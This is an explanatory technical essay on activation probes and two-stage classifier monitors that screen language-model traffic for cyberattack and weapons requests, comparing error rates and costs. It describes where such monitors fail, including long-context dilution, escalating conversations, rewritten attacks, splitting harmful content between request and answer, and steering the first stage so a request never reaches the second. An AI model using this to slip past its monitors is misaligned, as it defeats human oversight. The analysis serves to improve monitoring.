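Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short ordinary requests and 41 conversations that escalate into an attack. None of the training inputs was very long. They deliberately made the test sets different from the training data, and some contain kinds of input that did not appear in training.

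The chosen threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates. False flags have a weight of 50 on each of two sets of ordinary traffic and 2 on harmless questions about security, while misses have a weight of 5 on each of five attack sets. The totals for ordinary traffic and attacks are 100 and 25, so one percentage point of false flags on ordinary traffic counts as much as four points of misses. Because attacks are rare, however, a single miss counts far more than a single false flag. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, those rates amount to about 10,000 false flags and four misses, which makes each miss 2,500 times as bad as a false flag.

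The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the requests.

| Test set and type of error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
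| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long contexts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Escalating conversations missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks using known evasion methods missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

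The selected probe misses about twice as many escalating conversations and rewritten attacks as Flash, while Flash flags about twice as many harmless security questions. Because their weaknesses differ, a combination can do better than either alone. The weighted error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and about 8% went to Flash (about 3% according to one passage of the paper). A combination with roughly a fiftieth of Flash's running cost also had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending more than the best share to Flash raised the error again, presumably because Flash then overruled correct classifications by the probe.

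The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that the 95% intervals overlap for most settings, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probe, because they trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. They also used the test data to find the best share of cases to defer, which tends to make the combination look better than it is. The weighted totals are also hard to reproduce. The stated weights and the rates in the table give 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, but the paper reports 2.64% and 2.04%.

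Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, missed 16% of the short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash or the selected probe. The probe also worked better when paired with Flash than with Pro at every level of cost.

### Errors outside the band

A stronger judge can catch a probe's error only if the probe's score falls inside the deferral band. Kramár and colleagues placed attacks before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code, and the averaging linear probe missed 99.13% of them. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 such requests, of which this probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed seven.

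Averaging token scores dilutes the signal from a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the surrounding code has 899,900 tokens that each score −1. The average is −0.9993, compared with −1 for the code alone. Any band of uncertain scores wide enough to send this prompt to the stronger judge would in practice also send nearly every long harmless prompt.

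Attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others, helps only to a limited extent. If each harmful token gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens have only about 0.6% of the total weight. An attention probe trained on short inputs missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Training a similar probe on long inputs cut the miss rate to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

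The selected probe instead takes a maximum over short windows. For each window of ten tokens ending at position t, it computes a weighted average

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j,

where v_j is the value of token j, α_j is its attention weight and the sums run over the window. It does this for each of ten attention heads, which have separate weights and values. The highest window average then represents the whole input. In the example above, a window inside the harmful request scores 5 however much code surrounds it.

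Scoring more windows creates more chances for a false flag. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others, an input with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of a false flag. Averaging within each window reduces this risk, since one unusual token is not enough to produce a high score. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens, without averaging, detected every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

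Kramár and colleagues changed only how a linear probe combines its token scores, replacing the overall average with the maximum of a moving average. The miss rate on long attacks fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, but the false-flag rate rose from 0.5% to 13.55% on ordinary long requests and from 8% to 75% on harmless security conversations.

These results probably understate what linear probes can do. On other datasets, the study's linear probes did clearly worse than ordinary logistic regression, and Kramár and colleagues attribute this to training settings chosen for larger probes. But poor settings would not explain why the averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

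### Anthropic's two-stage monitors

Anthropic's systems use a one-sided version of the band. The first stage lets low-scoring cases through and sends everything else to a second stage, so it never blocks anything by itself. If the first stage costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and a share f of harmless cases reaches the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

In their 2025 study of requests for help with biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave harmful cases out of this formula because such cases are so rare. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model, the second stage uses as much as the guarded model, and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the guarded model's compute.

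The monitors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, at false-flag rates from 0.1% to 10%. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much computation as the guarded model. A probe of the same kind that instead took the highest value of a moving average, with half the weight on the newest token, did about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much computation as the guarded model. Using this second probe as the first stage of a two-stage monitor cut the computation needed for monitoring by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy.

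For some settings, the pair did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes. Suppose the second stage alone flags 1% of harmless cases and misses 5% of harmful ones, while the first stage sends it 10% of harmless cases and 98% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the pair flags only 0.1% of harmless cases and misses 6.9% of harmful ones. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold to catch more harmful cases, while still flagging fewer harmless ones than the second stage would alone.

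The test did not include attackers who adapted to the monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker can make the first stage confidently classify a request as harmless, the request will never reach the second stage.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system, tested against people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could split harmful content between a request and its answer. To counter this, the newer classifiers judge each answer together with its request.

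In the final system, a linear probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, also scores the exchange. The final score combines the two values from before the sigmoid:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

A probe value of 3 and a classifier value of −2 combine to give 0.75, so the classifier's value does not simply replace the probe's. The table compares four successive systems. A "serious bypass" is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

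| System | Relative computation | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

During the month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and fewer than one in 100 of those ended in a flag. The probe would be unusable if every exchange it passed on were refused.

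The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If serious bypasses were as frequent as in the first system, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between systems. More encouragingly, nobody found a single method that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

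The probe also helped when it wasn't used to save computation. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to evade safeguards, with each monitor set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain.

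### Error rates in newer systems

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory after each token, so earlier messages can affect later scores. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work sessions, where each passage contains one request, action or explanation.

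The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of harmful passages with thresholds set the same way. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, which suggests the harmless test sessions were unusually difficult.

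The 93.1% figure excludes many of the cases closest to the boundary. A language model produced the labels by working through a series of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabelled if plausible answers led to different verdicts. Alfano and colleagues excluded those passages from both training and testing.

They also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attack attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attempt still succeeded unflagged for 16 of 88 harmful goals. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures do not measure how well the probe would resist attackers who could learn from its decisions.

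The 0.56% figure is the share of coding sessions flagged, while the 0.05% figure for Anthropic's system is a share of individual queries, so the two are not directly comparable. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a session of 11 queries would have a 0.55% chance of at least one.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to the reported technique. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards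 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. False flags then do less harm, though they are just as common. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and 55.56% when the blocked ones counted as failures. The safeguards therefore blocked at least 37% of the questions, far above any plausible rate for ordinary traffic.

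### When both judges make the same mistake

The judge's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its value in a deferral band, because the deferred cases are often the hardest ones. If the first stage lets through a share a of harmful cases and defers a share d, and the judge misses a share m_d of the deferred ones, the total miss rate is

a + d·m_d.

Suppose the first stage misses 2% of cases and defers another 20% to the judge. If the judge misses 5% of the deferred cases, the two stages together miss 3% of all cases. If the judge shares the first stage's weaknesses and misses 40% of the deferred cases, the total rises to 10%. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's errors on deferred cases rather than on a general benchmark.

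In the four-ingredient example, a second linear judge fitted to the same balanced data would add no information, because it would share the first one's errors, as the members of an ensemble do. The second judge has to represent combinations of ingredients or use information the first lacks.

In the Gemini results, the selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 20.65%. If Flash reviewed everything the probe missed and their errors were independent, 8.8% of these attacks would get past both. If the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed, 20.65% would get past both. These estimates assume that Flash reviews every attack the probe misses, but a narrow band would let some of them through without review.

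Two stages with different designs can still make the same errors. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was trained on scores from another Anthropic classifier, and the external classifiers were trained on the same exchanges as the probe. A mistake in the written policy or the labels could therefore affect both stages, even if their scores are only moderately correlated on known attacks. Both stages may also be weak on long inputs. Alfano and colleagues found that probes and text monitors both did worse on passages later in a session, though differences in content could explain some of the decline.

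Which judge is better can also depend on the type of input. The probe beat the text monitors on passages from long sessions, but on single cybersecurity requests all three text monitors did better than the probe at false-flag rates below 10%. Sending every uncertain case from the probe to a text monitor could therefore improve decisions about single requests but worsen some decisions about long sessions.

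A stronger judge that reads the same text also cannot recover facts missing from it. Passing the ten identical scan requests to a larger model would cost more but would not separate the attacker from the nine defenders. To tell them apart, the second stage would need evidence from outside the message.

To find errors outside the uncertain band, a developer can send the second judge a small random sample of the cases that the first stage scores as clearly safe. If the judge flags any of them, the band is too narrow or the first stage has a blind spot. Even if it flags none, both stages may have the same blind spot, so people with independent evidence also need to check part of the sample.
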